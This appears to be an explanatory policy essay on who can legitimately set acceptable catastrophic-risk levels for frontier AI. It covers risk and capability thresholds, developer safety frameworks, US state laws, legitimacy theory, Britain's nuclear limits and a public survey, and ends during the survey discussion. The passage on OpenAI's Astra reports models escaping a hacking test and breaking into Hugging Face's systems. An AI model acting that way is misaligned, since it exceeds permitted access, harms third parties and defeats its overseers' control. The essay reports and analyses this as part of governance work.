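# Who Can Set Acceptable AI Risk Before Regulators Do? Citizens' Assemblies, Experts, Auditors and Industry Bodies

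## What is an AI risk tolerance, and who sets it now?

Frontier AI developers, the best known of which are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The abilities that make these models useful to a chemist or a programmer could also help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Some researchers also think a future model could escape human control and do great damage without anyone directing it. Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system contributes to mass deaths or comparable damage. A company that trains or releases a frontier model accepts some of this risk on behalf of everyone who might be harmed, and almost none of them have a say in the decision.

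In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A *risk tolerance* is the level of risk that someone has decided to accept. A *risk threshold* is a written risk tolerance that states a probability and severity of harm an activity must not exceed, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. A company can tolerate a risk for years without writing the level down, though many writers treat the two terms as synonyms. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by releasing a model. They saw no sign that any developer had a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

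Developers used *capability thresholds* as a stand-in for risk thresholds. These are model abilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. They are practical because a developer can test for them, for example by checking whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a pathogen. Whether anyone then dies depends on how many people want to attack, what materials they can get and how well society has prepared, and no test of the model measures those things.

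### How a risk threshold produces a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive their capability thresholds from a risk threshold. The company first writes down the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI system's abilities to actual harm. For a weapon, for example, someone must form the plan, obtain the materials, make the weapon and release it. Finally, the company sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would pass the risk threshold without new safeguards.

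The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the risk threshold allows AI to add a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic biological attack, and twenty groups a year would attempt one with a model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 5 in a million, since 20 × 0.000005 = 0.0001. The capability threshold is the level of biological skill above which the model would exceed that limit. A model that would raise each group's chance by 500 in a million could still go ahead, but only with safeguards that remove 99% of the added danger. If there were actually 200 groups, the same capability threshold would allow ten times the intended risk, possibly without the developer ever finding out.

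The main objection to this method is that it depends on guesswork, and Koessler and colleagues concede the point. Past incidents provide little data. The relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold intelligence about who might misuse them. A firm that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve.

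They still think the exercise is worthwhile. If a company sets capability thresholds by intuition, they may permit quite different amounts of risk in cybersecurity and in biology, and nobody would notice because the two risks aren't measured in the same unit. Writing down a limit beforehand also makes it harder for the company to decide that a model's risk is acceptable because the model is already finished and profitable. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where US regulators use broad safety goals to judge which specific requirements plants need.

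### Why the level is a value choice

Better estimates would not reveal which level to choose. Imagine two AI models. One carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, the other a 1-in-10 chance of causing a thousand. The expected number of deaths is the same:

- 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100
- 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

Someone who cares only about expected deaths should be indifferent between the two models. Many reasonable people would not be, but they could disagree about which is worse, and no further fact about either model would settle the disagreement. One person might weight large disasters more than proportionally, because a million deaths might overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that a thousand would not. If the weight grows with the square of the number of deaths, the model that could kill a million scores 100 million and the other scores 100,000, so the first is a thousand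 times worse. Another person might look at how often disaster would strike. Ten independent releases like the model that could kill a thousand carry a 65% chance of at least one disaster, against about 0.1% for ten releases of the other kind, so a society might well prefer the second kind because it would probably never cause a disaster.

Regulators in older industries face the same choice and often show their decision as a line on a graph, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the highest tolerable frequency on the vertical axis. A steeper line means greater aversion to large disasters. The limits below all come from Koessler and colleagues' survey of other industries.

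| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | no second limit given |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
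| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

For an accident of the same size, the British limit on transport is 100,000 times looser than the Swiss limit on installations and tunnels. The activities differ, and so may the cost of making them safer, but engineering alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Where a rule sets two limits, risks between them commonly have to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator must keep reducing the risk until the expense or delay of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone therefore has to judge how much money or delay a given reduction in danger is worth. When the estimates are poor, someone must also decide whether to err towards blocking a safe model or releasing a dangerous one.

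Some of the regulators based their numbers on risks that people already accept, such as driving, and a few tried to compare costs and benefits systematically. Most appear to have copied another industry or country. Copying is a weak method for AI, because its benefits may not resemble those of a tunnel or a reactor. Maritime regulators, for instance, borrowed from aviation a ratio of social benefit to risk of death, with benefit measured by company revenue. But a fundamental scientific discovery made possible by an AI model might add very little to any company's revenue.

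A risk limit also needs a defined scope. US authorities once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, roughly the same total. An AI developer would have to state whether its limit applies per model or per year, and whether it covers all causes of catastrophe or only biological attacks. Most importantly, it would have to state how it treats the risk from competitors. If each developer counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals already create, each may find its own contribution small while the total keeps growing.

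Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but regard regulators as, ultimately, "the most legitimate actors" to define them.

### Choosing, estimating and checking

Discussions of acceptable AI risk often treat three tasks as one, though they call for different qualifications. *Choosing the level* means deciding how much risk is worth taking, for what benefit, and who will bear it. *Estimating the risk* is technical work, and means working out how likely and how severe the harm from a particular model would be. *Checking that the level is kept* means finding out whether a developer ran the tests, installed the safeguards and stopped where it had promised to. A biologist may be excellent at estimating the risk but have no better claim than any other citizen to choose the level. An auditor can check whether a company kept to its limit even if the limit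 itself is unacceptable.

In aviation, the regulator sets the one-in-a-billion figure and the manufacturer has to show that its aircraft meets it. In frontier AI, one company usually does all three jobs, as OpenAI's handling of its model Astra illustrates. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the highest cybersecurity threshold in its own policy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored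 activity itself.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then set out the safeguards for release. The precautions were costly, and there is no reason to think them insincere, but OpenAI had written the threshold, run the assessment and decided which safeguards were enough.

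### What the developers' policies contain

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The main international promise about these frameworks is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". Companies could express these thresholds as estimates of risk, model capabilities, safeguards or conditions of deployment. This means a signatory could keep the promise without giving a probability, and the three largest developers have done so.

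Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company describes catastrophic risk as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", with no minimum number of deaths. Its aim for the industry is to keep such risk "reliably low". At each capability threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" for safety, for example that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its models. Anthropic puts no figure on "low", "strong" or "significantly". The numbers in the policy, such as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, describe capability rather than acceptable risk.

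Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report, in which it must explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It too states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company rates the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) as "low", and considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed a severe and pervasive form. Two readers could agree with both phrases while assuming probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

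Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors, receive the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds relatively little to dangers that other developers' systems create anyway. Sometimes an outside reviewer must also comment on the report.

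Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter on paper. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard by itself. Its central argument is that the danger to the public depends on all developers together, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances.

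The company had also found its own thresholds hard to apply. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. The episode supports Koessler and colleagues' concern about estimation. The change also makes Anthropic's tolerance depend on what its competitors do. The company promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals have strong safety measures and it must catch up with them. In other cases it may pause but does not commit to doing so.

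Anthropic used that kind of discretion on 30 November 2026, when it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). People who worry about AI will probably welcome the decision, but they had no more part in it than in earlier releases.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, defines severe harm more clearly, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Once a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development. The framework thus quantifies severity but sets no numerical limit on likelihood.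 An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company began rewriting the document, most of which dates back to 2023, after the Hugging Face incident.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is based on capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company's own governance bodies decide whether the case for releasing it is adequate. That version doesn't give a maximum probability of catastrophe either.

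### What public rules require

Frontier AI laws in the United States and Europe have changed what developers must disclose, but none of the main ones sets an acceptable level of catastrophic risk.

In the European Union, the AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold determines which models come under scrutiny but doesn't measure how dangerous they may be, and the legal definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of deaths. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories define their own risk tiers, chiefly by capability, and explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, accordingly has a section on "systemic risk acceptance determination"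 and tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a document for specific legal obligations and says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The law specifies how large a disaster must be to count, but leaves each company to decide in its framework how likely such a disaster may be before the company has to stop. The state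 can then hold the company to the tolerance the company has chosen.

New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach. New York's legislature originally set the cut-off in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before amendments brought the law closer to California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits strengthen checking but don't change who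 chooses the acceptable level of risk.

Federal legislation had largely stalled as of 30 November, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The FRONTIER Act, which would have the government license private auditors, is still a proposal. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The White House has not published its framework for testing frontier models, so the public cannot tell whether it contains a limit on risk.

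### Who developers think should decide

The companies rarely defend this arrangement in principle. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, argues that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation. It proposes a federal framework that would build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and override state laws on the same risks. Before release, the most capable models would undergo a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce.

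The plan gives government much less power than its opening pages suggest. CAISI would evaluate models and recommend safeguards, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI has a fair practical point, since CAISI is young and giving a veto to an agency that cannot run the tests might only cause delay. Publishing the findings would also make a reckless release more embarrassing. Even so, the government would estimate the risk and the company would still decide how much of it to accept. OpenAI's later *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the labs to act jointly and for government to intervene so that safety keeps up with capabilities, but it defers concrete proposals on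 pace.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a general pacing of frontier development, and speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over the improvement of AI entirely. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed. He writes that people can never reduce the risk to zero, but the right choices can make it "very small". This is a reasonable account of how effort affects risk, but it does not specify how small the risk must be to be acceptable.

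Anthropic comes closer to naming who should answer in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company thinks it would probably be best if third parties could decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate. It says national regulators that take on this role should harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. In the shorter term, Anthropic suggests, standards organisations, auditors and other independent bodies might review the arguments and hold developers to high standards by voluntary means. Judging a safety argument adequate means accepting the risk that remains, so a body that did this would be choosing a level of risk for the public as well as checking the company's work.

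## What would make a non-state body's choice of risk level legitimate?

Suppose a private standards body announced that frontier AI may carry no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of killing a million people. The limit might be sensible, in that well-informed people who had weighed the benefits would have picked a similar one. Developers might follow it, and the public might not object. Someone could still reasonably ask what gave the body the right to choose for everyone else.

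*Legitimacy* is an institution's right to rule. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes it from *perceived legitimacy*, the widespread belief that an institution has that right. People have a reason to comply with a legitimate institution's rules even if they disagree with some of them. For example, someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has a reason to follow even a silly one. A developer that keeps to a risk limit only because it would have chosen the same limit anyway hasn't accepted anyone's authority, and will probably stop when the limit conflicts with its interests.

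Perceived legitimacy is hard to measure. Scharpf (2007) points out in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* that people may comply because they feel they ought to or because they fear a penalty. What people tell pollsters also matches their behaviour only loosely. A poll that found high trust in an AI safety panel would therefore be weak evidence that people would accept an unwelcome decision from it, and no evidence that they should. Acceptance still matters in practice, especially for a private body that has no police or courts to enforce its decisions.

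A legitimate body can also be wrong about the risk. Buchanan and Keohane set the standard for legitimacy below the standard for justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and if everyone withheld support from institutions that fell short of their own ideal, few institutions would survive to be improved. A person who thinks the limit on AI risk should be ten times stricter could accept the body's right to set the limit and still campaign to change it.

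### Participation, results and process

Many political scientists sort arguments about legitimacy using a distinction Fritz Scharpf introduced in 1970. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) explains it through Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Under *input legitimacy*, people should obey because they participate in government and its decisions express their own preferences. Under *output legitimacy*, people should obey because the government solves problems they could not solve alone, without abusing minorities or individuals. In a later essay, Scharpf wrote that on further reflection he would give output legitimacy priority.

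Supporters of expert panels can appeal to output legitimacy. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, cite Scharpf's point that all advanced democracies justifiably delegate some decisions to courts, central banks and technical agencies. But a constitution or legislature gave those institutions their powers, and the political system can revise those powers. A panel that appointed itself to set acceptable AI risk would have no such mandate.

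It is also hard to base a body's authority over rare disasters on its results. If one body permits a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year and another permits 1 in 100,000, the first has a 99% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe and the second has a 99.99% chance. After ten years without one, the public would have almost no evidence about which kind of body it had. And to judge whether the results were good, people would first have to decide how much danger to accept for how much benefit, which is the choice at issue.

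Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, thinks Scharpf's pair, participation and results, leaves out the process between them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she calls this process *throughput* and judges it by whether it is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. She argues that good results can sometimes make up for limited participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that a good process is unlikely to persuade the public to overlook a failure in either. A corrupt or biased process, however, damages confidence in both. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), she calls process indispensable but no substitute for participation or results.

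Schmidt's argument concerns the European Union, but it also matters for AI because process is the part of legitimacy that private bodies can most easily improve. They can publish minutes, disclose conflicts of interest and invite comments without anyone's permission. If she is right, a body could do all of this well and still be unable to give a good account of who authorized it to decide.

### Institutions without an electorate

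Buchanan and Keohane wrote about organisations such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund, whose decisions affect people everywhere although no world electorate exists. They argue that the consent of governments is not enough to make such organisations legitimate. Many governments are tyrannies that have no legitimacy themselves and so cannot confer it, and a weak democracy would suffer badly if it stayed out of the WTO, so its consent is barely voluntary. They also argue that legitimacy cannot require global democracy, because the world has neither the institutions nor the shared public life to support it.

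They propose several conditions instead. The institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights such as physical security. It should provide benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and its conduct should roughly match its own procedures and goals. It should also give outsiders the information they need to challenge its performance, its goals and how it is held accountable for them.

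The last condition goes further than ordinary accountability, because it requires that outsiders be able to dispute who the body should answer to. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. An AI standards body could be accountable to its member companies in the same way, with audited budgets and regular votes, and still do little for the people at risk. If the body keeps refusing to give outsiders information, they may fairly presume it has something to hide, as a buyer would of a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

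This account gives only limited support to a self-appointed body. Buchanan and Keohane discuss institutions that states created, and they presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states. A private AI body would therefore be presumed illegitimate at first.

### Private rules for timber and fish

Some private bodies make rules without authority from any government. *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) examines certification schemes for products such as timber, fish and coffee. It draws on more than 230 interviews and 21 country-level analyses, mostly about forestry.

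Their leading case is the Forest Stewardship Council. Environmental and social groups created it in 1993 after governments failed to negotiate a binding forest convention. The council's environmental, social and economic chambers have equal voting weight, and governments cannot formally participate. Auditors certify that companies follow its rules, and buyers along the supply chain can insist on certified wood.

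Bernstein and Cashore expect non-state certification schemes to gain authority in three phases. The firms that join first already nearly meet the standard, so certification costs them little and sets them apart from competitors. The scheme must then attract firms with worse practices, which creates pressure to relax the rules just as campaigners want to tighten them. If the scheme survives, firms and campaigners eventually come to treat it as the proper place to settle their disputes. No scheme had fully reached that phase when they wrote.

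An AI body would have a harder time. A shopper who dislikes destructive logging can buy other wood, but the people at risk from an AI model may not be its customers, and the customers may want the most capable model. Partial coverage also achieves less. Some forests are better off if half the world's timber companies log responsibly, but a single frontier developer that exceeds a risk limit can still cause a catastrophe, even if every other developer keeps to the limit.

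Whose acceptance counts also matters. Bernstein and Cashore define political legitimacy as a community's acceptance of shared rule as appropriate and justified, which is closer to perceived legitimacy than to Buchanan and Keohane's right to rule. An agreement between AI companies and a few campaign groups might satisfy everyone who took part but leave out nearly everyone exposed to the danger. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, had a milder version of this problem. The consumer-goods company Unilever dominated its development, many environmental and social groups stayed away, and the council overhauled its governance after complaints of a "democratic deficit".

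Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, notes that private environmental and social schemes face much stricter democratic demands than state-led ones. He thinks philosophical standards such as Buchanan and Keohane's are useful for criticism and reform, but doubts that meeting them will satisfy the demands people actually make. He also argues that an institution doesn't govern in any meaningful sense if its members reconsider their support with every decision. A voluntary AI scheme has this problem if developers can leave whenever a rule becomes expensive.

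### People who cannot opt out

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle appeals because of a problem Scharpf describes, which is that governments answer to people inside their borders, but their choices also affect people outside them. In the 1990s, the interest rates set by Germany's central bank could put French workers out of a job, though nobody in France had voted for the policy.

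The principle is hard to apply. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that nobody can list the people a decision will affect before knowing what the decision will be, so the principle has to cover everyone it might affect. For catastrophic AI risk, that means everyone in the world and people not yet born. They include patients with diseases that better AI might help to cure, who would lose from an overly strict limit, so a body that represented only people who fear AI would also fail the principle.

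Individual consent is a weak basis for a non-state body's choice of risk level, because people cannot opt out of global AI risk. Scharpf cites the Roman-law maxim that someone who has consented cannot claim damages, and Koessler and colleagues include the consent of affected individuals among the criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. Consent works for a drug trial because a patient can refuse to join, but someone who stops using chatbots would still be exposed to an engineered pandemic. If a weak state's consent to the WTO is barely voluntary because staying out is so damaging, an individual's supposed consent to a risk they cannot avoid is even less meaningful.

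Requiring everybody's actual consent would be too strict, because any one person could then forbid airports, lorries and power stations, all of which put bystanders at some risk. A weaker requirement is hypothetical consent, under which a risk is permissible if people would reasonably accept it in return for the benefits. This is a useful check on fairness, but it leaves open who decides what people would reasonably accept. Compensation cannot make up for missing consent either. Companies can compensate people they injure but not people they kill, and few could pay for a catastrophe. Future people can neither agree nor object, so someone alive now has to speak for them.

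States regularly impose catastrophic risks without consent when they keep nuclear weapons, license reactors and fund research on dangerous pathogens. Defenders of AI developers may point to this, and it does show that a lack of individual consent doesn't settle whether imposing a risk is legitimate. But people in a democracy can vote against their government and sue it, and those who make the rules usually have to live under them. Although these checks don't amount to consent, they give citizens some control over the risks they bear, and citizens have no comparable control over an AI company.

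Foreigners don't have that control over another country's government either. Buchanan and Keohane argue that democracies tend to disregard outsiders, which they see as a deep flaw from any cosmopolitan point of view. The comparison with states therefore counts against governments more than it excuses companies. Kenyans have not given an American regulator permission to put them at risk, any more than they have given it to an American company, although governments can at least negotiate with one another on their citizens' behalf.

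### Six tests

These accounts disagree about the basis of legitimacy, but together they suggest six tests for any body that offers to choose a level of AI risk:

1. *Authorisation.* Have the people who will bear the risk, or governments that answer to them, given the body the power to choose?
2. *Representation of those at risk.* Does anyone speak for the people outside the room, including foreigners and future generations?
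3. *Independence from developers.* Could the body choose a level that the companies hate and still keep its funding, staff and access?
4. *Competence.* Do its members understand the risk estimates, and how uncertain they are, well enough to know what they are choosing?
5. *Openness to challenge.* Can outsiders see the reasoning, dispute it and get the decision changed?
6. *Power to bind.* Do developers have to comply when it costs them money or a lead over their rivals?

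Buchanan and Keohane treat their substantive conditions as matters of degree, so an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of them more fully. These tests work the same way, with two qualifications. If Schmidt is right about process, a great deal of openness will not make up for missing authorisation. And power to bind adds to legitimacy only in combination with the other qualities, though a body without that power is only giving advice.

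### Britain's limits on nuclear risk

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared aviation with nuclear power, food and medicines and found it typical in leaving the choice of risk level to the state. Britain's nuclear limits are a good case to test because the regulator published its reasoning.

Between 1983 and 1985, a public inquiry led by the lawyer Sir Frank Layfield spent 340 days examining a plan by the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board to build a nuclear reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Objectors could give evidence and cross-examine the board's witnesses, but they had to pay their own way. Layfield recommended that the project go ahead and that the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable. The government approved Sizewell B in March 1987, but HSE did not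 publish *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* until 1988, so ministers accepted the reactor's risk before the public could read what the limit was.

HSE set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public living near a plant, and considered anything below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. The 1992 revision gave a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. HSE justified the public limit partly by comparison with road accidents, which then killed about 1 in 10,000 people a year. It used "tolerable" to mean a risk that people will live with for its benefits, if they are confident that someone is controlling it.

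Risks between the upper and lower limits had to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a rule that grew out of a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Suppose 1,000 people live near an older plant, and each faces a 1-in-50,000 chance per year of dying because of it. Over 40 years, that comes to 0.8 expected deaths. A new cooling system would halve the risk, preventing 0.4 expected deaths. If society values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. The operator cannot refuse merely because the system costs £1 million. It can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the regulator takes that to mean more than ten times the benefit, the operator must pay for the system if it costs up to £8 million.

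According to Behrens and Özcan, British regulators now rely on this rule more than on fixed numbers. Operators submit a *safety case*, a document that lists the hazards and argues that the remaining risk satisfies the rule. The regulator judges each case individually. This leaves room for engineering judgement, but much of the choice about risk then takes place in technical exchanges that few members of the public will follow.

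HSE invited comments on the 1988 document, and a second inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, considered it before HSE produced the 1992 revision. Participants chose to take part, and many represented organisations. Nobody asked a cross-section of the population to choose a risk level.

The British process does well on power to bind and on competence. HSE's nuclear inspectors could enforce safety through the licences that every plant needed to operate. The process also does fairly well on openness, given the inquiries and the revision. On authorisation, Parliament had created HSE by statute in 1974 and could overrule it, but never voted on the limits. HSE was separate from the electricity board, but its independence was imperfect because both belonged to a state whose government wanted more nuclear power. Representation was the weakest point. Employers, trade unions and local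 authorities had a voice in the commission that oversaw HSE, but future generations and people in Ireland or France did not. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had just shown that a nuclear accident could affect people in other countries, and it led to restrictions on British sheep farms for as long as 26 years.

HSE's numbers would be a poor guide for AI. Its public limit protects an individual near a plant, and HSE separately discussed accidents that kill many people. If each of the world's 8 billion people faced a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of dying because of AI, the expected toll would be 800,000 a year. At 1 in a million, the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, it would still be 8,000.

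### A provisional right to decide

No public body has chosen a limit for catastrophic AI risk, so perhaps a second-best body could have a temporary right to choose one. Bernstein and Cashore observe that private schemes multiply where effective public regulation is absent, which explains why such bodies appear but does not show that they have any right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane give a better argument. They allow that a flawed institution may be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it has the resources and the will to correct its flaws. Lefkowitz's *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) similarly holds that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement.

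This argument is strong for AI. Developers are already choosing a level of risk, so leaving the choice unmade is not an option. A body more independent and more open than the developer would be an improvement. Waiting for the state could also take a long time. Behrens and Özcan note that several high-risk industries got comprehensive safety rules surprisingly late, often after a disaster. For example, the United States introduced its safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after a series of failures that included the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976.

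However, necessity justifies only limited authority. After a road accident, drivers have good reason to obey a passer-by who directs traffic until the police arrive, but not if she stays for a month and starts setting speed limits. By the same reasoning, a provisional AI body has a better claim to declare a risk too high than to declare the remaining risk acceptable. If its limit is too strict, companies lose revenue and the public waits longer for the benefits, but a later authority can relax it. If the limit is too lax, people may die from a risk that nobody was entitled to permit. Delay can also lead to deaths, for instance by holding up a medical discovery, so this argument supports temporary caution but not an indefinite ban.

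A more cynical worry is that companies that fund a private body might also lobby against a public regulator, then cite the lack of one as the reason their own body has to decide. The body would then have a weak claim to that power, because its funders would have helped create the need for it. A provisional body could address this suspicion by sharing its data with governments, supporting the creation of a public authority and setting an end date for its own mandate.

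A non-state body should lose its standing to set the risk level once a public authority can take over. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's legitimacy comes into question when a significantly better alternative is feasible and switching to it would not be too burdensome. The public authority would not have to choose the same level. If a legislature picked a looser limit after an open debate, the non-state body could criticise it and developers could voluntarily keep to the stricter one, but the body could no longer claim the right to decide. It should lose its standing earlier if it breaks its own rules or hides information, or if developers ignore it so often that the public gains nothing from it.

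Another problem with the claim that no competent public body exists is that the shortage of public expertise mainly affects estimating the risk and checking the developers' work. A government may lack engineers who can test a frontier model, but a parliament does not need them to decide whether its citizens should run a 1-in-10,000 or a 1-in-a-million risk. HSE compared its limit with deaths on the roads, which any legislator could understand. A lack of technical staff in government is a good reason to let outsiders measure the risk for a while, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much of it the public should bear.

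## How much catastrophic risk do people say they would accept?

If choosing a level of risk takes no special training, pollsters can ask the public what level it would accept. They have questioned people about AI in many countries, but mostly about how worried they are or which laws they want. Few pollsters ask how large a chance of catastrophe would be acceptable.

### The Queensland survey

The University of Queensland's 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence asked people how much catastrophic risk from AI they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports answers from 933 Australians. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the survey's 2024 edition recruited people from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and state, and such panels can differ from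 the population in ways that quotas don't correct.

Three results bear on how much risk people would accept:

- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

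The answers about delay show that most respondents put safety ahead of speed. They don't show that respondents find a 0.5% risk acceptable, because respondents might have waited longer for 0.05%. The question about climate change and lifespans comes closest to measuring risk tolerance, because it includes both a probability and what people would get in return.

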